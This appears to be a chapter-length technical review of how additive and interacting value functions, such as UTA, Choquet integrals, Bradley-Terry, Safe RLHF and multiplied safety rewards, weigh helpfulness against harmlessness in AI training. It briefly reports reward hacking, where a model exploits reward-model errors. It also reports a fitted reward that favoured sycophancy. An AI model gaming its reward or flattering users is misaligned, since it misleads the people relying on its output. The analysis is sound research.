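Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*, build w from the steps between breakpoints. On the three-by-three grid, let h₁ be 1 if a response reaches helpfulness level 2 and 0 otherwise, let h₂ be 1 if it reaches level 3, and define s₁ and s₂ in the same way for harmlessness. Then

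w = k₁₁h₁s₁ + k₁₂h₁s₂ + k₂₁h₂s₁ + k₂₂h₂s₂.

A positive k is a bonus for reaching both levels, and a negative k is a penalty. Liu and colleagues allow either bonuses or penalties for a given pair of attributes, but not both. They also require that the total value never falls when an attribute improves.

One bonus is enough for the rater who dislikes risk-free refusals, whose three judgements no additive function can match. Take u = (0, 0.10, 0.40), v = (0, 0.15, 0.25) and k₁₂ = 0.35, so that every risk-free response that isn't a refusal gains 0.35. Then

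- (1,2) scores 0.15 and (2,1) scores 0.10
- (2,3) scores 0.70 and (3,2) scores 0.55
- (3,1) scores 0.40 and (1,3) scores 0.25.

The rater prefers the first response in each line, as required. In this function, removing the last slight risk adds 0.10 to the value of a refusal and 0.45 to the value of an answer.

No number of added interactions can resolve the contradiction about dangerous detail if the model is monotone, meaning that its value never falls when an attribute improves. The rater in this case prefers a full answer to a partial one when there is no risk, but prefers the partial answer, (2,1), to the full one, (3,1), when there is some. A monotone model must rank (3,1) at least as high as (2,1), because (3,1) is more helpful and equally harmless.

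Without the monotonicity rule, a single penalty is enough. Start with the rater from the earlier examples, u = (0, 0.35, 0.45) and v = (0, 0.35, 0.55), and subtract 0.20 from full answers with some risk:

| | Partial answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Slight risk | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Some risk | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Without the rule, a few careless judgements could make a function prefer less helpful answers. An analyst who suspects that detail can be dangerous could drop the rule only for risky responses.

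Some interactions involve more than two attributes. In *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023) develop a model without a monotonicity rule that can include a term for any group of features. Their main example is the one in which three features are each good but bad together, like the ingredients, amounts and procedure for a dangerous chemical. Pair terms can't represent it. With pair terms only, and a value of 0 for an option with no features, the value of all three features must be

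f(123) = f(12) + f(13) + f(23) − f(1) − f(2) − f(3).

In the example, every pair of these features is better than any of them alone, so f(123) has to be positive. But the person ranks having all three below having none.

### The two-additive Choquet integral

Decision analysts often model interactions with the Choquet integral, which gives weights to groups of attributes as well as to single ones. The two-additive version stops at pairs. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, write it with minima and maxima. For helpfulness x and harmlessness y, both on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

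C(x, y) = a₁x + a₂y + b min(x, y) + c max(x, y),

where a₁, a₂, b and c are at least 0 and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both scores are high, so a large b means that the attributes complement each other. A large c means that one can substitute for the other. The function is always monotone, so it can't resolve the contradiction about dangerous detail either.

It also fails for the rater who dislikes risk-free refusals. With levels 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 0.5 and 1, the preference for (1,2) over (2,1) requires

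0.5a₂ + 0.5c > 0.5a₁ + 0.5c,

so a₂ must exceed a₁. The preference for (3,1) over (1,3) requires a₁ + c > a₂ + c, so a₁ must exceed a₂. Moving the middle levels doesn't help as long as both scales still run from 0 to 1, because the preference for (2,3) over (3,2) then fails. A poor result for a Choquet integral is therefore weak evidence that a rater's preferences are additive.

A good result for a Choquet integral can also mislead, because an analyst who compares it with a weighted sum may mistake the benefit of curves for an interaction. With a₁ = 0.2, a₂ = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the refusal A scores 0.3, the partial answer B 0.5 and the full answer C 0.2. A weighted sum can't rank B first, but an additive function with curves can. The fair comparison is therefore with an additive function that has curves.

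The Choquet integral can be fitted by different methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues train theirs by gradient descent inside an image classifier, with a loss that extends logistic likelihood to several classes, while Liu and colleagues fit one with a quadratic program.

### How many numbers the interactions need

An additive function of n attributes with three levels each has 2n steps. Pairwise interactions add four numbers for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of attributes. The two-additive Choquet integral needs one weight per attribute and only one number per pair, because min(x, y) + max(x, y) = x + y makes one of the two terms redundant. The scale fixes one of the numbers in each model.

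| Attributes | Steps in an additive function | Extra numbers for all pair terms | Two-additive Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 180 | 55 |
| 89 | 178 | 15,664 | 4,005 |

The extra numbers that interactions require are manageable for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, but they become an obstacle when raters score dozens of attributes. Liu and colleagues keep the function small by letting each attribute interact with at most one other, but the program must search for the best pairs. Their model took about 50 seconds with four attributes and about 1,000 seconds with eight. Without interactions, it took about 20 seconds with either number of attributes.

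Gilbert and colleagues look for a short list of terms instead. In their example with four features, a model with every term for single features, pairs and triples would need 14 numbers, but five are enough to reproduce the preferences. Several equally short lists may fit the same preferences, so the method predicts a new preference only when all the shortest lists imply it.

### Nine datasets from decision analysis

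Liu and colleagues tested four models on nine public datasets, with 120 to 1,728 items and four to eight attributes each. The task was to sort items into ordered classes, such as better and worse cars, rather than to judge pairs. UTADIS, the sorting version of UTA, minimises the total error by linear programming. The researchers fitted their own model, both with and without pair terms, using a quadratic program that separates the average values of neighbouring classes and penalises large steps in the curves. The table gives the percentage of new items that each model put in the right class.

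| Dataset | UTADIS | Choquet integral | Own model, additive | Own model, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Den Bosch | 82.5 | 85.3 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| CPU | 92.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| Breast cancer | 71.1 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| Auto MPG | 84.3 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| Employee selection | 86.1 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Mammography | 82.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Employee acceptance | 81.1 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
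| Lecturer evaluation | 83.0 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 91.7 |
| Car evaluation | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| Average | 83.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 88.7 |

The models in the last two columns differ only in the pair terms, so the gap between them shows how much accuracy the additive form loses. Adding interactions raised accuracy on every dataset, by 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points and by 2.3 on average. The additive version was 2.9 points better than UTADIS on average, although both are sums of piecewise-linear curves. Better fitting of the additive function therefore improved accuracy slightly more than adding interactions did. A comparison of only UTADIS and the best model could wrongly attribute the whole 5.1-point gap to additivity.

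The Choquet integral did about as well as the additive model, better on five datasets and worse on four. The integral allows interactions between all pairs of attributes but has no fitted curves. Liu and colleagues blame the common scale, which forces the same kind of curve on every attribute.

The gain of 2.3 points may be slightly too high, because the researchers reported each model's most accurate variant, and the version with interactions had more variants to choose from. They found the gain statistically significant on all nine datasets, but the tests probably overstate the certainty because the 100 repetitions of cross-validation used the same items and so were not independent.

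Better predictions also don't guarantee that the fitted interactions are real. Liu and colleagues applied their model to official grades for 282 Polish research units in the humanities and social sciences, which the ministry had assessed on four attributes. The additive version was 95.6% accurate, compared with 96.0% for a version with interactions that multiplied the steps, as in the formula for w, and 95.9% for one that took their minimum. Scientific activity interacted with material results in the multiplying version, but with non-material results in the minimum version. An analyst who used either model to describe the ministry's priorities would reach a conclusion that depended on the choice of formula, even though that choice hardly affected accuracy.

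### Ten AI raters and simulated people

The additive form lost almost no accuracy in a test closer to AI training. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten AI raters score 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, on attributes such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. They then predicted an overall preference score from the ten scores and measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in preference scores that a model explains.

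| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Neural network on the ten scores | 0.578 |
| Additive function with smooth curves | 0.575 |
| Best linear baseline | 0.544 |
| Average of the ten scores, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Best single AI rater, rescaled | 0.353 |

The neural network had the same inputs as the additive function but could also represent any interaction between the ten scores. The difference of 0.003 between them is therefore a direct estimate of what the additive form loses, and it is too small to distinguish from zero with about 400 test answers. The gap between the additive function and the linear baselines is harder to interpret. The baselines fitted a line to either the average score or the best single score, so the additive function may have gained from weighting the ten attributes separately as well as from fitting curves.

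The study is weak evidence about safety. A language model simulated the preferences by playing 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one chosen at random for each answer. When Sprejer and colleagues instead averaged all 14 characters' scores for each answer, R² rose to 0.695 for the additive function and 0.690 for the neural network. Much of the unexplained variation had therefore come from differences between characters rather than from the form of the function.

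Harmlessness was also among the attributes that contributed least to the predictions. If harmlessness hardly affects preferences in a dataset, an interaction between harmlessness and helpfulness can't affect them much either. The near-tie suggests that additive functions work well for ordinary questions about answer quality, but it doesn't show what they lose on harmful requests, such as when a user asks how to steal a car.

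### Why additive models often predict well

Psychologists noticed long ago that simple sums are hard to outperform. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study that predicted how a psychology department would rate 111 of its graduate students. The predictions combined test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college. They had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings when the weights were fitted statistically and tested on other students, and 0.48 when the weights were equal. The admissions committee's ratings, available for only 23 of the students, had a correlation of 0.19 with the department's.

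Dawes argues that people are good at choosing relevant attributes and scoring them but bad at combining the scores, whereas a formula combines them consistently. He also says that fitted weights are unstable in small samples and need 15 to 20 observations per attribute before they beat equal weights. By that rough standard, an additive function of 89 three-level attributes needs about 2,700 judgements, and one with all pair terms needs nearly 240,000. With fewer judgements, adding interactions could make predictions worse even if the interactions are real.

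His explanation requires each attribute to have what he calls a conditionally monotone relationship with the outcome, so that higher scores predict better outcomes whatever the other scores are. A rater who dislikes detail in dangerous answers violates this condition. His evidence also concerns outcomes such as later success, which a model of a judge can predict better than the judge does because it removes careless errors. A value function for AI responses has to predict the judgements themselves, so being more consistent than the rater does not make it more accurate, unless the judgements it predicts are averages or majorities.

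Conflict between attributes makes the test harder. Only nine of the grid's 36 pairs involve a trade-off. Any increasing function gets the other 27 right for a rater who always wants more help and less harm. For Bouyssou and Pirlot's ranking, which contains the three judgements about refusals, the best additive function gets only one pair wrong, such as (2,3) against (3,2). Its accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test:

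| Test pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs on the grid | 35 of 36 | 97% |
| Pairs with a trade-off | 8 of 9 | 89% |

Both rows use the same rater and the same function. If helpfulness and harmlessness were positively correlated across responses, most pairs would involve no trade-off, and the additive form would appear to lose almost no accuracy. In data from risky requests, the two attributes are often negatively correlated, so a larger share of pairs can reveal the additive form's error. Adding interactions could therefore improve accuracy by only two or three points on a broad dataset but by much more on the pairs that developers care about.

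*Correlation, Conflict, and Choice* (1993) predicts that when attributes are more negatively correlated, people consider more of the relevant information and make more trade-offs. That would favour additive functions over rules such as rejecting every risky answer, although people's trade-offs may still involve interactions between attributes.

Evidence is mixed on whether additive models fail when people use other rules. In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) studied people choosing apartments from sets of different sizes. They fitted a compensatory model, in which strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. As they expected, the attributes people used changed with the size of the set, but the predicted loss of accuracy did not appear. A model can thus predict choices well while describing wrongly how people make them, so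 accuracy alone doesn't show that the trade-off rates a developer reads from the curves are right.

### A weighted sum of 89 attributes

People can also inspect and change the weights of an additive model, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had a Claude model turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or facilitating harmful acts. About 60% of the items concern helpfulness or avoiding harm. Many items rarely distinguished the responses in the experiments, so they used only 89, including every item whose weight they planned to change.

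The experiments used three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each one scored the responses on the 89 items and then ranked the responses to each request by how well they followed the constitution. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y).

Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to about 800 rankings per language model with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices among the remaining responses, where the chance of picking a response is proportional to e^r and r is the response's score. The method therefore belongs in the same category as an additive Bradley-Terry model. It uses no linear programming and fits no curves, but carefully chosen rubric items can partly replace them. For example, the rubric scores excessively harsh and excessively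 soft feedback separately, so a weighted sum can penalise both extremes.

The researchers compared the resulting ranking of responses with those of five neural reward models. On requests where help and harm conflict, the rubric reward for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as closely as the neural models agreed with one another. In a version that forced desirable behaviours to have non-negative weights and undesirable ones non-positive weights, the rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen, where 1 means the same order, but only 0.37 to 0.50 for GPT-OSS. Agreement was also lower on the study's other topics.

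These correlations don't measure what the additive form loses. The weights came from language models' rankings and the neural models were trained on other data, so the two may disagree because they reflect different preferences. The researchers also didn't fit a function with interactions to the same 89 scores, which would have isolated the effect of the additive form.

To change the trade-off, they increased the weights of four helpfulness items, such as engaging with the user's final goals, and left the harm items' weights unchanged. For each of 1,000 harmful requests from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, they used the modified reward to choose the best of up to four responses: the dataset's two answers, a version of the more harmful answer with less practical detail, and a refusal. They then trained each language model on the chosen responses and had another AI rater judge its new answers.

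All three trained models became more helpful and more harmful as the helpfulness weight rose, including on categories of harmful requests that the researchers had left out of training. The rise in harm is unsurprising, because they had selected requests for which the more helpful answer in the dataset was also the less safe one. More usefully, they could move along the trade-off by changing one setting, without collecting new judgements.

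The three-by-three grid shows how changing a weight affects the choice of answer to a single request. With the value h + 2s, the refusal A scores 7, the partial answer B 6 and the full answer C 5. Tripling the weight of helpfulness changes the scores to 9, 10 and 11, so the choice jumps from the refusal to the full answer. B never wins outright, because its weighted sum is always halfway between the other two. A trained model's behavior can still change gradually if different requests switch at different weights. With 89 scores, a softened answer also need not lie exactly halfway between the refusal and the full answer.

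Inspecting the weights also exposed a mistake. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models' ratings of poems, mathematical solutions and arguments depend less on whether users said they liked the work. The same incentive would have been much harder to find in a reward model that reads the text.

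Giving each objective its own weight doesn't guarantee that changing the weight will affect only that objective. Harmfulness stayed fairly stable when the weights on liberal and conservative arguments changed. But raising the helpfulness weight made some models' answers more liberal, especially Gemma's when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments.

One of the study's benefits, resistance to biased preference data, may come from the attributes rather than from adding their scores. The researchers altered hiring preferences to favour gender stereotypes. Neural reward models passed the bias on to the language models trained with them, while rubric rewards mostly did not. The rubric can measure whether a response treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits. A neural network limited to the same 89 scores would probably have had much of the same protection.

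Adding interactions would make the weights harder to use. An analyst would have thousands of pairwise weights to check, and the effect of raising the value of helpfulness would depend on each response's other scores. Developers who want adjustable weights may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy, but they need to know the size of the loss.

### A direct test with PKU-SafeRLHF

No published study appears to compare UTA and Bradley-Terry models on the same judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* includes overall judgements and four levels of harmlessness, so it would allow this comparison if an AI rater supplied helpfulness scores. The rater could use Gaebler and colleagues' scale from 0 to 3 for how fully a response does what the user asked, whether or not the request is desirable.

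The two scores give 16 possible combinations. An additive function has six free steps on this grid, three for each attribute, while a function with its own value for each combination has 15 free numbers. The nine extra numbers are the interactions. Three forms and two fitting rules then give six models:

| Form | Least total slack | Logistic likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Additive in the two scores | UTA | Additive Bradley-Terry model |
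| Free value for each combination of scores | Linear program with 16 values | Bradley-Terry model with 16 values |
| Neural network that reads the text | Network trained with hinge loss | Bradley-Terry reward model |

The top and bottom rows contain the four combinations of form and fitting rule. The gain from the first row to the second is the accuracy lost by using an additive form, and any further gain in the third row comes from the rest of the text.

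The analyst should divide the data by request, so that no request appears in both the training and test sets. Accuracy is the natural measure, because linear programming doesn't produce probabilities. The analyst should report it for all test pairs and separately for the trade-off pairs, in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless. If the additive and free functions disagree on 5% of the test pairs, a one-point difference in accuracy over 2,000 pairs would be about twice its standard error. The test set should therefore include at least 2,000 trade-off pairs.

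Fitting the models in the first two rows with and without the monotonicity rule would distinguish the two contradictions. If the free function beats the additive one even when neither is allowed to decrease, the data contain interactions like the dislike of refusals where there is no risk. If the free function does better only without the rule, and its values fall as helpfulness rises among severe responses, dangerous detail is the more likely cause.

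The second row could show a gain even if raters trade off helpfulness and harmlessness additively. This can happen if the AI rater marks harmful answers down on helpfulness, which the analyst could check by having people rescore a sample of responses. It can also happen if trade-off rates differ between kinds of request, which the analyst could check by repeating the comparison within each of the dataset's harm categories. Human raters made the overall judgements after seeing GPT-4's suggestions, so even a result that holds up under both checks would partly describe GPT-4's trade-offs.

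## Using the fitted function as a training reward

Developers fit value functions mainly to train language models. The model writes responses to many requests, the function scores them, and training adjusts the model to raise the average score. Ranking responses requires only the order of their scores, but the average also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a model can answer a group of requests in one of two styles. Responses in the first style always score 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Responses in the second style score 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness half the time, and 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness the other half.

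| Style | Average of h × s | Average of ln h + ln s |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) every time | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| (1, 0.5) or (0.1, 0.4), equally often | 0.27 | −1.96 |

The product and the sum of logarithms rank single responses identically, but as training rewards they favour different styles. Compared with its value for the steady style, the product is 0.25 higher for the good response and 0.21 lower for the bad one, while the sum of logarithms is 0.69 higher and 1.83 lower.

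### What order-based values leave open

If a model could choose its response to each request separately and at no cost, the gaps wouldn't matter, because it would always give the response with the highest value. In practice one network answers every request, so a habit such as giving more detail improves some answers and spoils others. Developers also usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which keeps its answers varied. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a known formula for the best model under this penalty:

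new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(U/γ),

where U is the response's value and γ is the strength of the penalty. The gap between two values therefore determines how much more often the model gives one response than the other.

UTA leaves these gaps partly open. Two of the functions that fit the three judgements about car theft (B over A, B over C and A over C) give the following results if the three responses start out equally likely and γ is 0.1:

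| Function | Refusal A | Partial answer B | Full answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = (0, 0.35, 0.45), v = (0, 0.35, 0.55) | 17% | 77% | 6% |
| u = (0, 0.30, 0.45), v = (0, 0.30, 0.55) | 33% | 55% | 12% |

With the second function as the reward, the model explains car theft in detail twice as often as with the first, although both functions reproduce every judgement. They also differ in how they rank refusing for certain against an even chance of B or C. Refusing is worth 0.55 under both, but the even chance is worth 0.575 under the first function and 0.525 under the second.

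More judgements would determine the gaps between fitted values more precisely, but the gaps could still be wrong. On finely graded scales, the ranking given by h × s fits only one additive function, ln h + ln s, apart from the choice of unit and zero. UTA would recover that function even if the rater judged mixtures by their average product, and it would then favour the wrong style in the first example. The additive form determines the gaps here, and the rater has not compared any mixtures. To learn how raters value mixtures, a developer could ask them to compare whole sets of responses, such as ten answers in one style and ten in the other.

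The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores measures how consistently raters choose one response over the other. Suppose raters prefer one response to a reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that with γ = 1, training on the raw scores increases the second response's probability relative to the first's about tenfold. If the reference answer is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses.

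### Multiplying helpfulness and safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training uses the reward r = h × s, where h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score. When scores can be zero, no additive function reproduces this reward exactly. Yuan and colleagues give a high helpfulness score to a response that does what the user asked, but also to one that helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives, so a refusal can earn a high reward. The safety score is 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and between 0 and 1 for a minor one.

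A response with a severe violation earns nothing, but when the product is averaged over many responses, good answers can offset violations. A model whose answers are always fully helpful, with 90% of them safe and 10% severe violations, has an average reward of 0.90. A model that is always safe, with a helpfulness of 0.85, gets only 0.85. The sum of logarithms would rule out the first model, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

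Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, and compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. For 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, three to five people rated the safety of each response and chose the more helpful response in each pair.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
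| Test model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when asked which response better balanced helping and avoiding harm. In the controlled test, the share of responses rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 requests about biological risks, an AI rater judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in much more than safety training.

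These results support the training method as a whole but provide little evidence about whether multiplying the two scores helped. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, and its reward distinguished minor violations from severe ones and gave credit for useful refusals. Adding the same two scores might have worked as well, but the published experiments don't test this.

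### Adding log-sigmoid rewards

Wang and colleagues start with separate Bradley-Terry reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine their scores as

U = ln σ(r_h − r_h*) + ln σ(r_s − r_s*),

where the starred scores belong to reference responses and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a gap between scores into a probability. Each σ is therefore the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the response to the reference on that attribute. The sum is the logarithm of the chance that it beats both references, provided that the two judgements are independent once the response is known. Without that assumption the two reward models can't determine the joint chance, because it could depend on an interaction.

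This reward is additive in the two scores. Each term rises almost linearly well below the reference and flattens out above it, so a very high score on one attribute can't make up for a poor score on the other. For example, suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each attribute, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores have the same sum. With the curved terms, the first response has a 0.81 chance of beating both references and the second only 0.45, so training with γ = 1 multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by 1.8.

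The references act as weights, because lowering the reference for harmlessness makes that term flatten sooner, and training then concentrates on helpfulness. As with explicit weights, the developer chooses the references, and the raters' judgements don't determine them. The references also have to vary with the request, because Bradley-Terry scores for different requests have no common zero. In a test on helpfulness alone, the curve with a single fixed reference did worse than the raw score.

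The researchers trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' data and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. They compared their curved reward with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both attributes. The curved reward did clearly better, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses.

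Part of the gain came from less reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model. But the curved reward also did better when training had barely changed the model, which left little opportunity for reward hacking. Both rewards are additive, so the experiment supports using curves but doesn't test interactions. The measure of success also resembles what the curved reward maximises, which probably exaggerates its advantage.

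### Setting a limit on average harm

The third approach gives harm a limit instead of a value. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on their judgements of helpfulness and a cost model C on their separate judgements of harmlessness. Their method, Safe RLHF, solves

maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C being at most −d,

where d sets how strict the limit is. They would have liked to keep the cost of every response at or below zero but found that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. A limit on the average is weaker. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though the tenth response may be very harmful.

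Training solves this problem by using the reward R − λC and adjusting λ as it goes. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. At each step the reward is a weighted sum, and therefore additive, but no rater has said how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. Instead, λ depends on the limit and on the requests used in training. A more dangerous mix of requests raises the average cost and therefore λ, which applies to every request, including harmless ones.

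After three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of harmful responses to test requests fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model much more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the first round with training that used seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Since both methods use weighted sums, the advantage must come from changing the weight during training or from finding a weight that wasn't among the seven.

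Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety margin by requiring

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and K depends on how many responses they sample. They then test the trained model on new requests and discard it if they can't be confident that its average cost is within the limit. With GPT-4 as judge and 100 requests, their model won on harmlessness in 46% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost in 29%. On helpfulness it won 55% and lost 30%. It also met all five limits they tried, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though they ran each test only once.

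The standard deviation turns the cost term into a curve. With average cost m and standard deviation σ, each training step uses a reward equivalent to

R − λ[C + K(C² − 2mC)/(2σ)].

This is still additive, but if a response's cost is already more than σ/K below the average, lowering the cost further reduces the reward, because an unusually safe response also increases the spread. UTA's rule that curves may not fall would exclude this.

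The limit on cost also doesn't necessarily match what people consider safe. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons, so that a cost of zero marks the boundary between the two. Chittepu and colleagues used only comparisons, which don't determine the level of a Bradley-Terry score. Their statistical guarantee covers the average cost, but nothing in the training makes a cost of zero the boundary between safe and unsafe.

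### Do weighted sums miss the best compromises?

A common objection to weighted sums is that they miss concave parts of the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one attribute without a loss on another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. On a graph of one attribute against the other, points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards to the farthest position where it still touches an available option. Where the front bends inwards, the line can touch the ends of the bend but not the options between them.

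Suppose the partial answer about car theft scores (1.9, 1.9) instead of (2, 2), while the refusal stays at (1, 3) and the full answer at (3, 1). With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the three weighted sums are

- 3 − 2w for the refusal
- 1.9 for the partial answer
- 1 + 2w for the full answer.

The scores of the first and last answers always average 2, so at least one of them beats the partial answer's 1.9, and no weight selects the partial answer. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection for helpfulness and harmlessness, though they say only that concave fronts may arise.

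The objection doesn't apply to additive functions with nonlinear u and v. For the rater with u = (0, 0.35, 0.45) and v = (0, 0.35, 0.55), the partial answer is now worth 0.63, still more than the refusal at 0.55 or the full answer at 0.45. An additive function can select any response on the front. If u jumps from 0 to 1 at that response's helpfulness and v does the same at its harmlessness, only a response at least as good on both attributes gets 1 from both, and no other point on the front qualifies.

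A model that refuses half the time and gives the full answer half the time has average scores of (2, 2), better than (1.9, 1.9) on both attributes. Mixing responses in this way removes any concave part from the front of average scores. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof of this for a broad class of decision problems. In those problems, every point on the front therefore maximises some weighted sum. Policies can still tie, as at w = 0.5, where the refusal, the full answer and all mixtures of the two have a weighted sum of 2.

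Lu and colleagues object that a language model's average scores depend on its parameters in a highly irregular way. This irregularity may stop training from finding a good mixture, but it doesn't show that the front bends inwards. A language model can mix refusals and full answers by varying its opening words and continuing to match them.

The value assigned to such a mixture depends on whether the rater's curves are applied before or after averaging. The rater above values the coin flip at 0.50, the average of 0.55 and 0.45, and so prefers the partial answer at 0.63. A weighted sum can't express this preference, because the average of weighted sums equals the weighted sum of averages, which is higher for the coin flip. Applying the rater's curves to the average scores wouldn't help either. At (2, 2) they give 0.70, because the averages don't show that half the users get no help and the other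 half get instructions a thief could use. The curves have to score each response before averaging.

### Interference during training

Even with a sensible reward, training can improve some attributes while another gets worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that after a small training step of size η, the average of an attribute changes by about

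η × Cov(attribute, reward),

where the covariance is over the model's own responses to a request, averaged over requests. With an additive reward, the covariance for helpfulness is

Cov(h, u(h)) + Cov(h, v(s)).

The first term can't be negative if u never decreases. The second is negative when more helpful responses tend to be riskier, and if it is larger in magnitude than the first, helpfulness falls even though the reward includes it. Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C equally often and the reward is h + 2s. The terms are then 2/3 and −4/3, so training lowers helpfulness. This loss is intended, because the reward ranks the refusal first. Lu and Jiang define interference as a marked fall from an attribute's peak while another attribute improves. Their definition doesn't separate intended losses from unwanted ones.

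In their main experiments, they trained small language models to solve mathematical problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They compared their new method of combining the three rewards with nine existing ones. Interference appeared in 19 of 30 runs, always as a loss of accuracy, and 18 of those 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base ended at 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone, but at 35.9% when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards.

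The comparison included a nonlinear method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which gives most weight to whichever objective is furthest from its target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base it kept more accuracy than a fixed weighted sum, but its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which was almost as accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the fixed weighted sum was the only method to show interference. Several of the other methods also use weighted sums but change the weights during training, so avoiding interference there didn't require a nonlinear formula.

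Lu and Jiang's method, one of these, raises an objective's weight when the covariance between that objective and the training signal falls below a target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its best setting raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, with some loss of brevity. But the covariance formula describes only the next step, and accuracy fell from its peak in these runs even though its covariance with the reward was almost never negative.

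The 2025 study by Lu and colleagues also reports gains over fixed weights, mostly on mathematical problems. One of its two methods multiplies the whole reward by a larger number after a step that extends the front. In nine comparisons with ordinary training, it usually improved some objectives and sometimes all three, but in the balanced setting it slightly lowered accuracy with two of the three training algorithms. A common multiplier leaves the trade-off between objectives unchanged, so better weights can't explain these gains. The other method changes the weights according to how much learning on each objective contributes to overall improvement.

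Ambadkar and colleagues trace part of the problem to PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. PPO uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. If an action has an advantage of 1 on one objective and −0.9 on another, weights of 0.5 each give a total of 0.05. Once the action's probability has risen to PPO's limit, a positive total produces no further update, so the −0.9 on the second objective has no effect. Ambadkar and colleagues instead apply the limit to each objective separately and then add the results.

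In tests on simulated robots, the change increased how much of the range of possible trade-offs the trained system covered. Compared with combining the objectives first, this measure rose from 1.50 to 3.76 for a walking humanoid, but only from 1.23 to 1.30 for a one-legged hopper. The change isn't neutral between objectives. In the example, the second objective now pushes the action's probability back down, even though the action is slightly better than expected by the weighted sum.

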